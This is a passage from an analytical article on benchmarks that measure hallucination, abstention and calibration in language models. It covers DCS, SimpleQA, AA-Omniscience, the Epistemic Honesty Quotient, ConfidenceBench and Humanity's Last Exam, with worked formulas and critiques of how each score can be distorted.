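Burns says that DCS is intentionally not a proper scoring rule. He argues that a factual question has a fixed answer, so the aim should be trustworthy behaviour rather than a calibrated probability for each option. The drawback is that a model can score higher by exaggerating its confidence. Suppose a question has two options, and a model estimates a 70% chance that A is right and a 30% chance that B is. Reporting those probabilities gives an expected DCS of 0.7 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.16, while reporting 100% for A gives 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.40. With equal weights, the best report is full certainty when the top option is more than 50% likely, and complete abstention when it is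 less likely. DCS penalises misplaced probability in a model that hasn't been optimised for it, but as a target it would reward the same exaggeration as the linear score.

To apply it, Burns added an "I don't know" option to 12 existing benchmarks and calculated the probability six small models gave each option. On half of the benchmarks, every model scored below 0. The highest score was 0.19, for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, where its accuracy was 67.8%. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, Mistral 7B scored −0.34. Scoring only its top choice, as 1, 0 or −1, gave almost exactly 0, so most of the loss came from probability on wrong options that this simpler score doesn't count.

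Burns reads the negative results as a sign that the models have a significant tendency to hallucinate, but the number of answer options explains some of the pattern. A model that spreads its probability evenly over four options, with nothing on "I don't know", scores 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5, while on two options it scores 0. PIQA and COPA, where all six models had positive scores, are two-option tests, and the PIQA scores were between 0.002 and 0.033. A negative DCS on one benchmark and a positive one on another may therefore reflect the number of options more than any difference in how the model handles uncertainty.

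## Benchmarks with one short gold answer

The scores from the previous section are easiest to apply to questions with one short gold answer, such as a name, a date or a number. A grader can sort thousands of replies into a few categories, and anyone who has the counts can recompute the score with a different penalty for errors.

### SimpleQA

OpenAI released SimpleQA in 2024. Its grader marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted, which separates a model that guesses from one that abstains. In 2025, OpenAI used it to compare o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini, which had similar accuracy but very different error rates. The table shows their results per 100 questions, scored in two ways.

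| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24 | 22 |
| Wrong | 75 | 26 |
| Abstained | 1 | 52 |
| F-score | 24% | 30% |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | −51 | −4 |

Out of every 100 questions, o4-mini answered 51 more than gpt-5-thinking-mini. It got 2 more right and 49 more wrong, so gpt-5-thinking-mini scores higher if each wrong answer loses more than about 0.04 of a point (2/49). If each wrong answer loses 1 point, both models score below zero, which is worse than abstaining on every question.

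SimpleQA's own summary score is the F-score, the harmonic mean of accuracy and the share of attempted answers that are right. It equals 2c/(n + m) for c right answers and m attempts on n questions. The F-score also puts gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead, but it discourages guessing much less. An extra guess raises the F-score, on average, whenever its chance of being right is above half the current F-score. For gpt-5-thinking-mini, that threshold is 15%, compared with 50% under a penalty of 1.

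OpenAI notes that some models now reach almost 100% accuracy on SimpleQA. These models make too few errors for an evaluator to learn much about whether they hedge when they are wrong, so a newer benchmark needs harder questions.

### How AA-Omniscience works

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, published AA-Omniscience in November 2025. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and the sciences. Jackson and colleagues had GPT-5 write them. An automated agent turned facts from authoritative sources into questions with short, exact answers, then revised or dropped questions that were ambiguous or depended too much on the source text. For example, many cases could answer "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?", so the agent narrowed the question to a Privy Council case decided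 in 2020. It dropped a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified. Jackson and colleagues also tested models from many developers on the questions and used the results to keep the set difficult.

During the test, a model has no search tool or documents. The prompt asks for only the answer and says that admitting to not knowing is better than giving a wrong answer, but it doesn't say how much better. Under the scoring, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 50%, and the prompt doesn't give that threshold.

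Another model then grades each reply. At launch this was Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview, which Jackson and colleagues chose because it agreed with human graders more closely than three other models did, though they give no figure for the agreement.

Under the grading prompt, some hedged guesses count as abstentions. In one of its examples, the question is who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy, and the gold answer is Carl Ginet. A reply that says it doesn't know, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet, counts as not attempted. A guess after "I don't know" is therefore neither rewarded if right nor penalized if wrong. The prompt has no example of a reply such as "I think it was Alvin Goldman", which commits to an answer and would presumably count as incorrect.

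Two other examples in the prompt seem to conflict. "100.2 million" is correct when the gold answer is 100 million, but "28.1 million" is only partially correct when the gold answer is 28. Cases like these are probably too rare to matter much across thousands of questions.

If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted answers, the two main measures are:

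- index = 100 × (c − i)/(c + p + i + a)
- hallucination rate = i/(p + i + a)

The index runs from −100 to 100. The two measures are linked through accuracy. If A is accuracy and H is the hallucination rate, both written as fractions, then wrong answers make up H(1 − A) of all questions and

index = 100 × (A − H(1 − A))

With this formula, a reader who knows any two of the three figures can work out the third.

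### Launch results and the model that never answers

Jackson and colleagues tested 36 models at launch, and only Claude 4.1 Opus, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 had an index above zero. The table shows four of the 36 and, in the last row, a hypothetical model that always abstains. The shares of wrong answers and the approximate indexes are calculated from the formula.

| Model | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, out of all questions | Index |
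|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | about 0 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | about −10 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | about −6 |
| Always abstains | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the same accuracy, but GPT-5 gave about 10 more wrong answers per 100 questions. Claude 4.1 Opus came first despite slightly lower accuracy because it abstained more. Its lead is real but small. With 6,000 questions, the standard error of an index near zero is about 1 point, so Grok 4's score is not distinguishable from zero.

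A model that abstained on every question would have come 4th out of 36. Jackson and colleagues call this a limitation, but add that no tested model came close to abstaining that often. The model that abstained most still attempted 42% of the questions, and the next attempted 65%. Jackson and colleagues suggest reducing the penalty for a wrong answer to half a point. Claude 4.1 Opus would then score about 20 and Claude 4.5 Haiku about 5, while a model that always abstained would still score 0. But the smaller penalty would also lower the confidence needed to justify an answer to 33%, so the benchmark would reward more guesses.

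Ranking a silent model fourth, above most of the other 33, seems defensible. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, a user who asked only these questions would have been better off without most of those models.

The hallucination rate has a more serious loophole, because a model that never answers gets a perfect 0% and ranks first. Even a model that does answer can have a low rate while giving more wrong answers than right ones. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest rate at launch, 26%, but gave about 22 wrong answers for every 16 right ones. A tiny model that got 2% of the questions right and 1% wrong, and abstained on the rest, would have a much lower rate, about 1%, although it would be almost useless.

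### The current results

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the question set with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed the 600 questions it had made public and saturated questions, which no longer separate the models. It also added new questions and corrected ambiguities and errors in others. Most models score lower on the new set because it is harder, so scores are not comparable across versions.

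The grader also changed in August 2026, from Gemini 3 Flash Preview to GPT-5.6 Luna. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that changing graders on three benchmarks, including this one, moved most models by less than a point on its Intelligence Index. That index averages several benchmarks, so the effect on a single hallucination rate could have been larger.

A different model now leads on each measure. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy (68%), Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate (4%), and Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score (the new name for the index), at 54. Gemini 4 Argon isn't among the top three on net score, so its accuracy can't be above about 49%. The formula gives most of the missing figures for the other two models. Figures marked "about" in the table are calculated.

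| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | about 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | about 5% | about 22% |
| Abstained or partially correct | about 37% | about 10% |
| Hallucination rate | 11% | about 69% |
| Net score | 54 | 46 |

Claude Fable 5.1 gets about 9 more questions right in every 100 than Gemini 4 Carbon, and about 17 more wrong. It would therefore score higher only if each wrong answer lost less than about half a point. Someone who checks every answer anyway might reasonably prefer Claude Fable 5.1.

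A model can make fewer errors than its predecessor and still have a higher hallucination rate. GPT-5's rate was 81% at launch. In April 2026, bb.lv's *GPT-5.5 at the Top of the AI Rankings* called GPT-5.5's rate of 86% "shockingly high". But GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly, up from GPT-5's 39%, so wrong answers fell from about 49% of all questions to about 37%. The rate rose because its denominator includes only the questions a model doesn't get right, and that group shrank by a larger proportion than the wrong answers did.

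The same denominator can penalise a model for learning something. Suppose a model gets 70 out of 100 questions right and 22 wrong, and abstains on 8. Its hallucination rate is 22/30, or 73%. If it then learns the answer to one of the questions it had abstained on, it still makes 22 errors, but its rate rises to 22/29, or 76%.

This affects the Intelligence Index, where accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10 points and 1 minus the hallucination rate counts for 5. The model in the example earns 8.33 of those 15 points before it learns the extra answer and 8.31 afterwards. The loss is tiny, but a benchmark shouldn't deduct anything when a right answer replaces an abstention. A model that never answers gets 5 points, while one with 30% accuracy and an 80% hallucination rate gets 4. Reporting the share of all questions answered wrongly alongside accuracy would avoid both problems, and Artificial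 Analysis already has the counts to do this.

### Difficulty and instructions

A model's index depends heavily on how hard the questions are. Suppose a model answers wrongly on half of the questions it can't get right and abstains on the other half. On a set where it gets 60% right, it gets 20% wrong and has an index of 40. On a harder set where it gets 30% right, it gets 35% wrong and has an index of −5. Its hallucination rate is 50% on both sets, so its index drops only because it knows fewer of the answers.

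Real models may also abstain more or less often as questions get harder, so their hallucination rates can change too. Jackson and colleagues warn that their groups of more and less reliable models might not stay the same on questions of a different difficulty. Rankings can also depend on the subject. At launch, Grok 4 Fast ranked 7th in science, engineering and mathematics but 16th overall. Only an expert should be able to answer the questions, so GPT-5's 49% rate of wrong answers doesn't show how often it is wrong about everyday matters.

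Instructions can matter even more than difficulty. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to guess on SimpleQA, it almost stopped abstaining. The AA-Omniscience prompt encourages abstaining, so models may abstain less often for users who give no such instruction. The prompt also discourages hedging by asking for just the answer, so the benchmark can't measure how often a model hedges unprompted.

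### The Epistemic Honesty Quotient

An evaluator can reduce the role of knowledge by asking mostly about things that a model shouldn't know. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, built a benchmark of 3,000 such questions, with 750 of each of these types:

- questions about people, places, organisations, concepts or works that the researchers made up
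- questions about events after the end of the model's training data
- questions about true but very obscure facts
- questions about a value that the researchers had blacked out in a document they gave the model

They sort each reply into one of four categories: abstained, hedged, asserted and right, or asserted and wrong. In a separate turn, they ask the model for its confidence from 0 to 100. The Epistemic Honesty Quotient (EHQ) combines three scores, each between 0 and 1:

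- EHQ1 is the share of replies that are abstentions or hedged answers.
- EHQ2 is 1 minus the confident-wrong rate.
- EHQ3 is 1 minus the calibration error of the asserted answers. To find that error, the researchers group answers into ten confidence bands and average the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, giving more weight to bands with more answers.

The weights are 0.30, 0.45 and 0.25. Şenol and colleagues chose them in advance, judging that an asserted falsehood does the most harm, and don't claim they suit every use.

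EHQ3 leaves out abstentions because the confidence that models report after abstaining means different things for different models. The prompt told models to report 0 if they had given no answer. One model did so after 6.9% of its abstentions, and the most compliant model did so after 79.6%. Some of the high confidence scores probably expressed confidence in the decision to abstain.

Across 14 models, EHQ ranged from 0.31 for GPT-4o mini to 0.81 for Claude 5 Sonnet. These results are for models answering without extended reasoning, since Şenol and colleagues rejected any reply for which the provider reported reasoning. Here are five of the models:

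| Model | EHQ1 | EHQ2 | EHQ3 | EHQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

Claude 5 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Haiku have almost the same total for different reasons. Claude 4.5 Haiku asserted fewer wrong answers, but Claude 5 Sonnet's confidence was much better at predicting which of its assertions were right. GPT-5.4-mini asserted a wrong answer to 63% of the questions, yet had the second-best calibration of all 14 models. Its stated confidence could help a user judge its answers, but the user would have to ask for it.

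EHQ1 and EHQ2 had a correlation of 0.99 across the models, which is mostly a product of the design. If CC is the number of asserted right answers and CW the number of asserted wrong ones among n replies, then

EHQ1 = 1 − (CC + CW)/n

EHQ2 = 1 − CW/n

EHQ2 − EHQ1 = CC/n

The two scores differ only by the share of answers that are both asserted and right. That share is zero for questions about invented things and blacked-out values, where no assertion can count as right, so the scores are identical on that half of the benchmark. The share was 4.8% for recent events and 23.6% for obscure facts. A set with more answerable questions would increase the difference between the scores.

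Substituting EHQ1 + CC/n for EHQ2 in the weighted total gives

EHQ = 0.75 × EHQ1 + 0.45 × CC/n + 0.25 × EHQ3

Calibration aside, an abstention or a hedged answer scores 0.75, an asserted right answer 0.45 and an asserted wrong answer 0. A model that is certain and right about an obscure fact therefore scores 0.30 less for asserting it than for hedging. A measure of honesty shouldn't penalise justified confidence in this way, even if a better calibration score can sometimes make up for the loss.

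A model that hedges every answer also gets full marks on EHQ1 and EHQ2, even if it invents a founding date for a nonexistent institute and adds "possibly". Şenol and colleagues acknowledge that blanket restraint gets the highest possible score on both, but point out that the total is then undefined because EHQ3 needs at least one asserted answer. This is a weak safeguard, since a model that abstained on 2,999 questions and asserted one right answer with 100% confidence would have an EHQ of 0.9999.

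To check whether models were refusing everything, Şenol and colleagues restored the missing value in 259 of the blacked-out documents and asked the same questions again. In 95.8% of the matched pairs, the model declined to answer when the value was missing and answered correctly when it was present.

The control also rules out one explanation for low scores, that some models can't find a fact in a short text. GPT-5.4-mini answered all 259 questions correctly but came 12th out of 14 on EHQ. But the control is deliberately easy (average accuracy was 99.2%), so it can't show whether EHQ depends on more demanding abilities.

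The researchers ran no such control for the other three types of question. A model could score high on invented institutes because it can identify them as invented or because it tends to decline questions about institutes in general. To tell these explanations apart, an evaluator would need similar questions about real but equally unfamiliar institutes.

The document questions also seem to test something different from the other three types. Across models, scores on those three types were correlated with each other (0.82 to 0.95) but had almost no correlation with scores on the document questions. Nova Pro came 10th on invented things and 1st on documents, while Claude 4 Sonnet came 1st on invented things and 11th on documents. Fourteen models are too few to prove that the two skills are separate, but a company choosing a model to answer questions from its own files should still test it on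 documents with missing information.

### Checking the EHQ classifier

A fixed set of rules assigned the four categories, with no person or language model involved. To check the rules, Şenol and colleagues had two people label 560 replies, 40 from each model, without seeing the model's name, the automatic label or each other's decisions. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

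The two people agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.91. The classifier's agreement with the final human labels was only 0.41. This rose to 0.67 when the only choice was between holding back and asserting, but the classifier was poor at recognising hedges. The categories are clear enough for people to apply, so the weakness is in the automatic rules.

The classifier mistook many cautious replies for assertions. In the sample, it understated EHQ1 by an average of 0.139 and EHQ2 by an average of 0.148. If GPT-4o mini's published EHQ2 of 0.35 is too low by 0.148, its confident-wrong rate is about 50% rather than 65%. The mistakes also affect EHQ3, because the calibration score included 23% of the replies that people labelled as abstained or hedged, as if they were assertions.

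The classifier's errors also favoured the Claude models. It understated EHQ1 by about 0.06 for the four Claude models and about 0.17 for the other ten. The Claude models took the top four places, and part of their lead comes from the classifier, but probably not all of it. If EHQ2 has a similar bias, the advantage is worth about 0.09 on the total, which is less than the 0.19 gap between the lowest Claude model and the next model, DeepSeek V4. With the human labels, the same four models came top in the sample and no model moved by more than three places. Anthropic's models also had the three lowest hallucination rates at the launch of AA-Omniscience, which used different questions and a different grader.

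A fault at a provider can also distort the scores. About a third of Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies broke off mid-sentence, and the classifier labeled the fragments as assertions. The model ranked anywhere from 6th to last depending on how the researchers treated these replies, so they left it out of the main results.

The human check supports the broad order of the models much better than their exact scores. It gives little reason to trust the published split between hedges and abstentions, and Şenol and colleagues advise against interpreting that split. Getting a hedge-when-wrong rate from this benchmark would require relabeling the replies, by hand or with a better judge.

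## Experiments that ask the model for a probability

Most of the benchmarks in the previous section record only whether a model answered and whether it was right, so they don't distinguish a 51% guess from a near-certain answer. An evaluator can distinguish them by asking the model to state its confidence in each answer, usually from 0 to 100. A judge then compares each answer with the gold answer. Each question yields a pair, such as "80% confident, wrong", and the evaluator can use these pairs to calculate calibration, discrimination and the scores for stated confidence.

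### Asking for the number

Experimenters can ask for a probability along with the question or after the model has answered. Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions, requires an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score in a single reply. Asking in a later turn ensures that the request can't change the answer. But the model then has to assess an answer that already appears in the conversation as its own, and an experiment described below found that this affects the probability it gives.

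Small changes to a prompt's wording can also affect calibration. In *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's reasoning models on GSM8k, a set of simple mathematics problems. o3 got 96.7% of them right but stated an average confidence of only 84%, and its calibration error was 24%. When the researchers asked it to explain its confidence score as well as its answer, the error fell to 9% with almost the same accuracy, although o3 still didn't explain its scores.

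*Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) tests seven versions of the confidence question. Some change the scale (0 to 1, 0 to 10 or 0 to 100%), and others ask for a "probability" or a "certainty" instead of a "confidence". Rewording this question changed the stated confidence more than rewording the prompt for the answer did. *DirEAG* (2026) notes that earlier studies also got different figures when they asked the model to list several candidate answers or to reason step by step first.

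The way researchers ask for a model's confidence can make a large difference to its measured calibration. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) measured the confidence of six open-weight chat models in the same answers in three ways. The average calibration error was 0.61 when the models gave a percentage and 0.50 when they chose from seven phrases between "very low" and "very high". It was 0.29 when the researchers used the probability that the model assigned to "true" when asked if the answer was correct. Calibration figures therefore depend on both the model and the prompt, and a comparison between models needs the same prompt for all of them.

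Experiments also need a rule for refusals, because a model that refuses may give no number. On Humanity's Last Exam, the judge is told to enter a confidence of 100 if a reply contains no confidence score. Taken literally, this rule turns a plain "I don't know" into a wrong answer with complete confidence. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which has four options per question, replaces a refusal with a randomly chosen option at 25% confidence. The paper rejects the simpler rule of leaving refusals out, because a model could then improve its score by refusing the questions it finds hard.

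Scoring a refusal as a random option with 25% confidence makes refusing score better than answering when a model is moderately confident. The refusal has an expected Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875, where lower is better. An answer with calibrated confidence p scores p(1 − p) on average, which is worse than 0.1875 whenever p is between 25% and 75%. At 50% confidence, for example, an answer scores 0.25 on average.

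### Expected calibration error

The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE, the same weighted average of gaps across confidence bins that the Epistemic Honesty Quotient uses:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin|

Here is an invented model with 100 answers in three bins:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Mean confidence | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Weight × gap |
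|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–40% | 20 | 30% | 10 | 50% | 20 points | 4 |
| 41–75% | 30 | 60% | 15 | 50% | 10 points | 3 |
| 76–100% | 50 | 90% | 40 | 80% | 10 points | 5 |

The last column adds up to 12 points, so the ECE is 0.12. The model is underconfident in the lowest bin and overconfident in the other two, but ECE doesn't show the direction of the error.

The ECE depends on where the bins begin and end. If the evaluator merges the two lower bins, they hold 50 answers with a mean confidence of 48% and an accuracy of 50%. Underconfidence in one bin offsets overconfidence in the other, and the ECE drops to 0.06. With a single bin for all 100 answers, it is 0.04.

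More bins avoid this cancelling but leave fewer answers in each. If a perfectly calibrated model states 70% for all 10 answers in a bin, its accuracy will miss 70% by about 11 points on average, by chance. With 1,000 answers, it will miss by about 1 point. ECE counts a miss in either direction as an error, so these misses don't cancel out across bins. If a perfectly calibrated model gave 200 answers spread evenly over ten bins, its ECE would still be about 0.07.

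ECE also can't detect whether a model discriminates between its right and wrong answers. The model in the table is right 65% of the time, so if it stated 65% for every answer, its ECE would be 0. The next table compares the model's original confidences with a constant 65%, using each bin's mean confidence for every answer in it.

| | Confidence as stated | Always 65% |
|---|---|---|
| ECE (lower is better) | 0.12 | 0 |
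| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.221 | 0.228 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.66 | 0.50 |

The constant confidence has the better ECE, while the varied confidence does better on the other two measures. The Brier score, which is proper, combines both qualities. Always stating the overall accuracy of 65% would score 0.2275. Miscalibration adds 0.016, the weighted average of the squared gaps in the first table. The weighted average of the squared differences between each bin's accuracy and the overall accuracy subtracts 0.0225, which leaves 0.221.

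A poor Brier score can result from miscalibration, poor discrimination or low accuracy, and the score alone doesn't show which. AUROC measures only discrimination. A report therefore needs at least accuracy, ECE and either the Brier score or AUROC.

Discrimination is a practical problem, especially for small models. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. If such a model were tested on easy questions, its ECE would look excellent.

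### ConfidenceBench

ffrench-Constant and colleagues released ConfidenceBench in July 2026. It has 200 private multiple-choice questions, 50 in each of four categories:

- spatial reasoning, such as where a marble ends up after someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over
- calculations in which one rounding error leads to a plausible wrong option
- looking up a word from memory, such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter book
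- "unknowable" facts, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day

The prompt asks for a letter and a probability, and explains that 100 means certain, 50 a coin flip and 25 a random guess. Fifteen models answered every question three times. One volunteer also took the test, with internet access and one minute per question.

The table shows some of the results. The last column, calculated from the accuracy, is the Brier score each model would have had if it had stated its average accuracy every time.

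| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
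| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview have the same Brier score. Gemini answered more questions correctly, but Claude's stated probabilities were more informative, improving on a constant probability by 0.079, compared with 0.040 for Gemini's. Gemini 2.5 Pro's probabilities were no better than a constant overall, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's were much worse. Nearly all of Flash-Lite's probabilities were either around 25% or above 80%, and the answers it rated above 80% were often wrong.

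ffrench-Constant and colleagues use a different baseline, the 0.1875 expected from random guessing at 25%, and report that five of the fifteen models did worse. That baseline mixes knowledge with calibration. Claude Opus 4.1 is one of the five, yet its confidence was still more useful than a constant. Conversely, a model with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's accuracy could beat 0.1875 easily without telling any of its answers apart.

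Small differences between the top scores mean little. The best two models beat the volunteer by 0.002, but their scores varied by 0.006 and 0.012 between runs, and that variation doesn't include the effect of which 200 questions were chosen for the test. The volunteer's result is also a little uncertain, because the accuracies in the four categories (88%, 92%, 56% and 28%) average 66%, not the reported 70.5%. The researchers conclude that more reasoning generally improves calibration, but the evidence is weak, since GPT-5 scored 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at standard and 0.121 at high.

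Most refusals were on the word questions, and most of those were objections to reproducing copyrighted text. These refusals don't indicate doubt, but they still affect the score. GPT-5 Nano refused 18.7% of the time, and its Brier score of 0.133 would be about 0.12 without those refusals.

On the unknowable questions, the better models usually stated 25% but were right far more often than that. ffrench-Constant and colleagues regard this as harmless underconfidence. However, the answer options may have contained clues, in which case the questions weren't fully unknowable. The prompt may also have contributed to the models' stating 25%, because it gives 25 as the number for a guess. The researchers acknowledge that stated probabilities may partly reflect the framing of the prompt.

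### The model's own answer and the same answer from a user

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it. They presented multiple-choice questions from MMLU in two versions of a conversation. In one, the answer appeared in the model's turn, and the user then asked how confident the model was that "your answer" was correct. In the other, the user's message contained both the question and the answer, and asked about "the answer". Both versions covered all four options of every question.

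Models were more confident in the answers presented as their own. The table gives the average difference in percentage points for the six open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, and for GPT-5.2.

| How the researchers measured confidence | Six open-weight models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 15.8 | 7.6 |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 | 11.2 |
| Choice from seven phrases | 26.8 | 22.2 |

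The difference varied widely between models. For stated percentages, it was 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 35.4 for Qwen3 30B. The effect also appeared on an open-ended version of MMLU, without answer options, where the average difference in stated percentages was 16.5 points.

This result is surprising because chat models often agree too readily with users. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model implicitly trusts its own process of producing answers. That is plausible, but besides the source of the answer, the two prompts differ in wording ("your answer" versus "the answer"), and one conversation has an extra turn. Changing only one of these at a time would show how much each contributes.

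The researchers recommend copying the model's answer into a user message before asking for its confidence. This lowered ECE by 0.18 on average for stated percentages. But the experiment's design makes any reduction in confidence look like an improvement. Only one of the four options is right, so the confidence in all four should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, it added up to between 198% and 315% for the model's own answers and between 135% and 243% for the user's. Subtracting a fixed amount from every score would also have improved ECE, and probably the Brier score, without helping to tell right answers from wrong ones. Comparing AUROC with and without the copying would show whether it adds information.

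Training models to follow instructions contributes more to the overconfidence than the conversation format does. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also used the probabilities of the answer letters to compare each model with its base version, which hasn't had that training. The training raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average, but it also raised ECE by 13.1 points. The conversation format added another 2.7 points to ECE.

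### Humanity's Last Exam

When Phan, Gatti and colleagues launched the benchmark *Humanity's Last Exam* in early 2025, they published calibration errors alongside accuracy. The errors ranged from 73% to 89%. OpenAI's o1, for example, got 8% of the questions right with an average confidence of 93%.

These figures come from a variant of ECE, the root mean square (RMS) calibration error. According to *AssertBench* (2025), the evaluator sorts the answers by confidence, divides them into bins of equal size, averages the squared gaps, and takes the square root. The evaluator chooses the bin size here too. *AssertBench* uses 50 answers per bin, while *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a test of proofs in theoretical computer science, uses 40. Squaring gives large gaps more weight, so the RMS error is never below the ECE for the same bins. For the invented model with three bins, the RMS error is 0.126 and the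 ECE is 0.12.

The launch figures probably exaggerate how overconfident those models were in general, because the organisers sent a question to human reviewers only if several leading models had failed it. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model is 90% confident on each of 1,000 candidate questions and gets 100 wrong. If only those 100 pass the filter, the benchmark will show 90% confidence and 0% accuracy. The full effect applies only to the models used in the filter, but newer models are likely to share some of their mistakes.

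Calibration errors have since fallen, though not steadily. The Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* gives Scale AI's figures from February 2026: 49% for GPT-5 Pro (31.6% accuracy), 46% for Claude Opus 4.6 (34.4%) and 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (45.9%). On Scale Labs' newer *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard, the top model has 54.8% accuracy and an error of 39%. The second has 46.5% accuracy and the lowest error on the board, 20%, while the third has almost the same accuracy and an error of 51%, so accuracy alone doesn't determine calibration.

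A model can have a lower calibration error without having better self-knowledge. In April 2025, o3's error was 34%, far below o1's 83%. Han and colleagues replaced each model's stated confidence with a random number from 0 to 100 and recalculated the error. o3's error rose only to 36%, so its stated confidence was not significantly better than random numbers. o1's error fell to 45%, so its stated confidence had been much worse than random. o3 had improved mainly by stating lower confidence, 55% on average, on a test where most answers were wrong.

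For a current model with accuracy near 50%, random confidence would give an RMS error of roughly 30%. The first-place model's error is higher than that, and the second-place model's is lower. Stating 55% confidence for every answer would bring the first-place model's error close to zero.

Errors in the gold answers also inflate the figures, because a right answer that the judge marks wrong looks like overconfidence. Phan and colleagues estimated that experts disagree with 15.4% of the answers. *HLE-Verified* (2026), which corrected questions and answers, reports that Gemini 3 Pro's calibration error fell from 56% to 49% on the full set and from 74% to 45% on the revised items.

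Claude Opus 4.6's calibration results depend heavily on the questions. It was slightly underconfident in all four ConfidenceBench categories, with an ECE of 0.069, but its calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam was 46%. The two benchmarks use different prompts and formulas, but not different enough to explain the gap. The model's confidence evidently doesn't fall far enough on questions much harder than usual, so a company should measure calibration on questions like the ones its users ask.

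### Stated numbers and ordinary replies

The main advantage of this design is that answers can be scored exactly, because nobody has to decide whether "probably" is a stronger claim than "I believe". A company can also request a confidence score without showing it to users and send low-scoring answers to a person or a stronger model, if its own tests show that the score separates right answers from wrong ones. Those tests matter because in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of document search, 72% of wrong answers came with high stated confidence.

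Asking for a probability gives much weaker evidence about ordinary conversation. People rarely ask a chatbot for a percentage, so they see only the wording of the answer, which can express a different level of confidence. A model might write "The capital of Australia is Sydney" and then, when asked how likely that is to be correct, say 40%. The evaluator would record a doubtful answer, but a reader who never asked would see an unhedged claim.

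On the Epistemic Honesty Quotient benchmark, GPT-5.4-mini stated many wrong answers without hedging, but the probabilities it gave were well calibrated. Well-calibrated probabilities are a sign that a model has usable information about its own errors. To find out whether the model conveys that information to users, an evaluator has to score the hedges in its replies.

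## Studies of the hedges models write unprompted, and how readers take them

Evaluators study the hedges that models write unprompted by collecting replies to ordinary questions, checking them against reference answers, and judging how sure each reply sounds, which is the difficult part.

### Turning wording into data

The simplest method is to count hedge words. A program labels a reply as hedged if it contains a word or phrase such as "might", "probably" or "I think". But the label doesn't show what the hedge applies to. In "The capital of Australia is Sydney, which is probably its best-known city", "probably" applies only to the side remark, and the wrong answer is unhedged. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* includes a similar example from a real model. OLMo2 13B was asked who directed the film *Anything Else* and told to express any uncertainty. Its reply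 named Woody Allen without a hedge, then expressed uncertainty about whether he was the sole director.

Some hedge words also have other uses. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 115 phrases from psychological research on how people express probability, including "can" and "positive". A simple word search would therefore count "aspirin can thin the blood" as doubtful and "a positive test" as confident.

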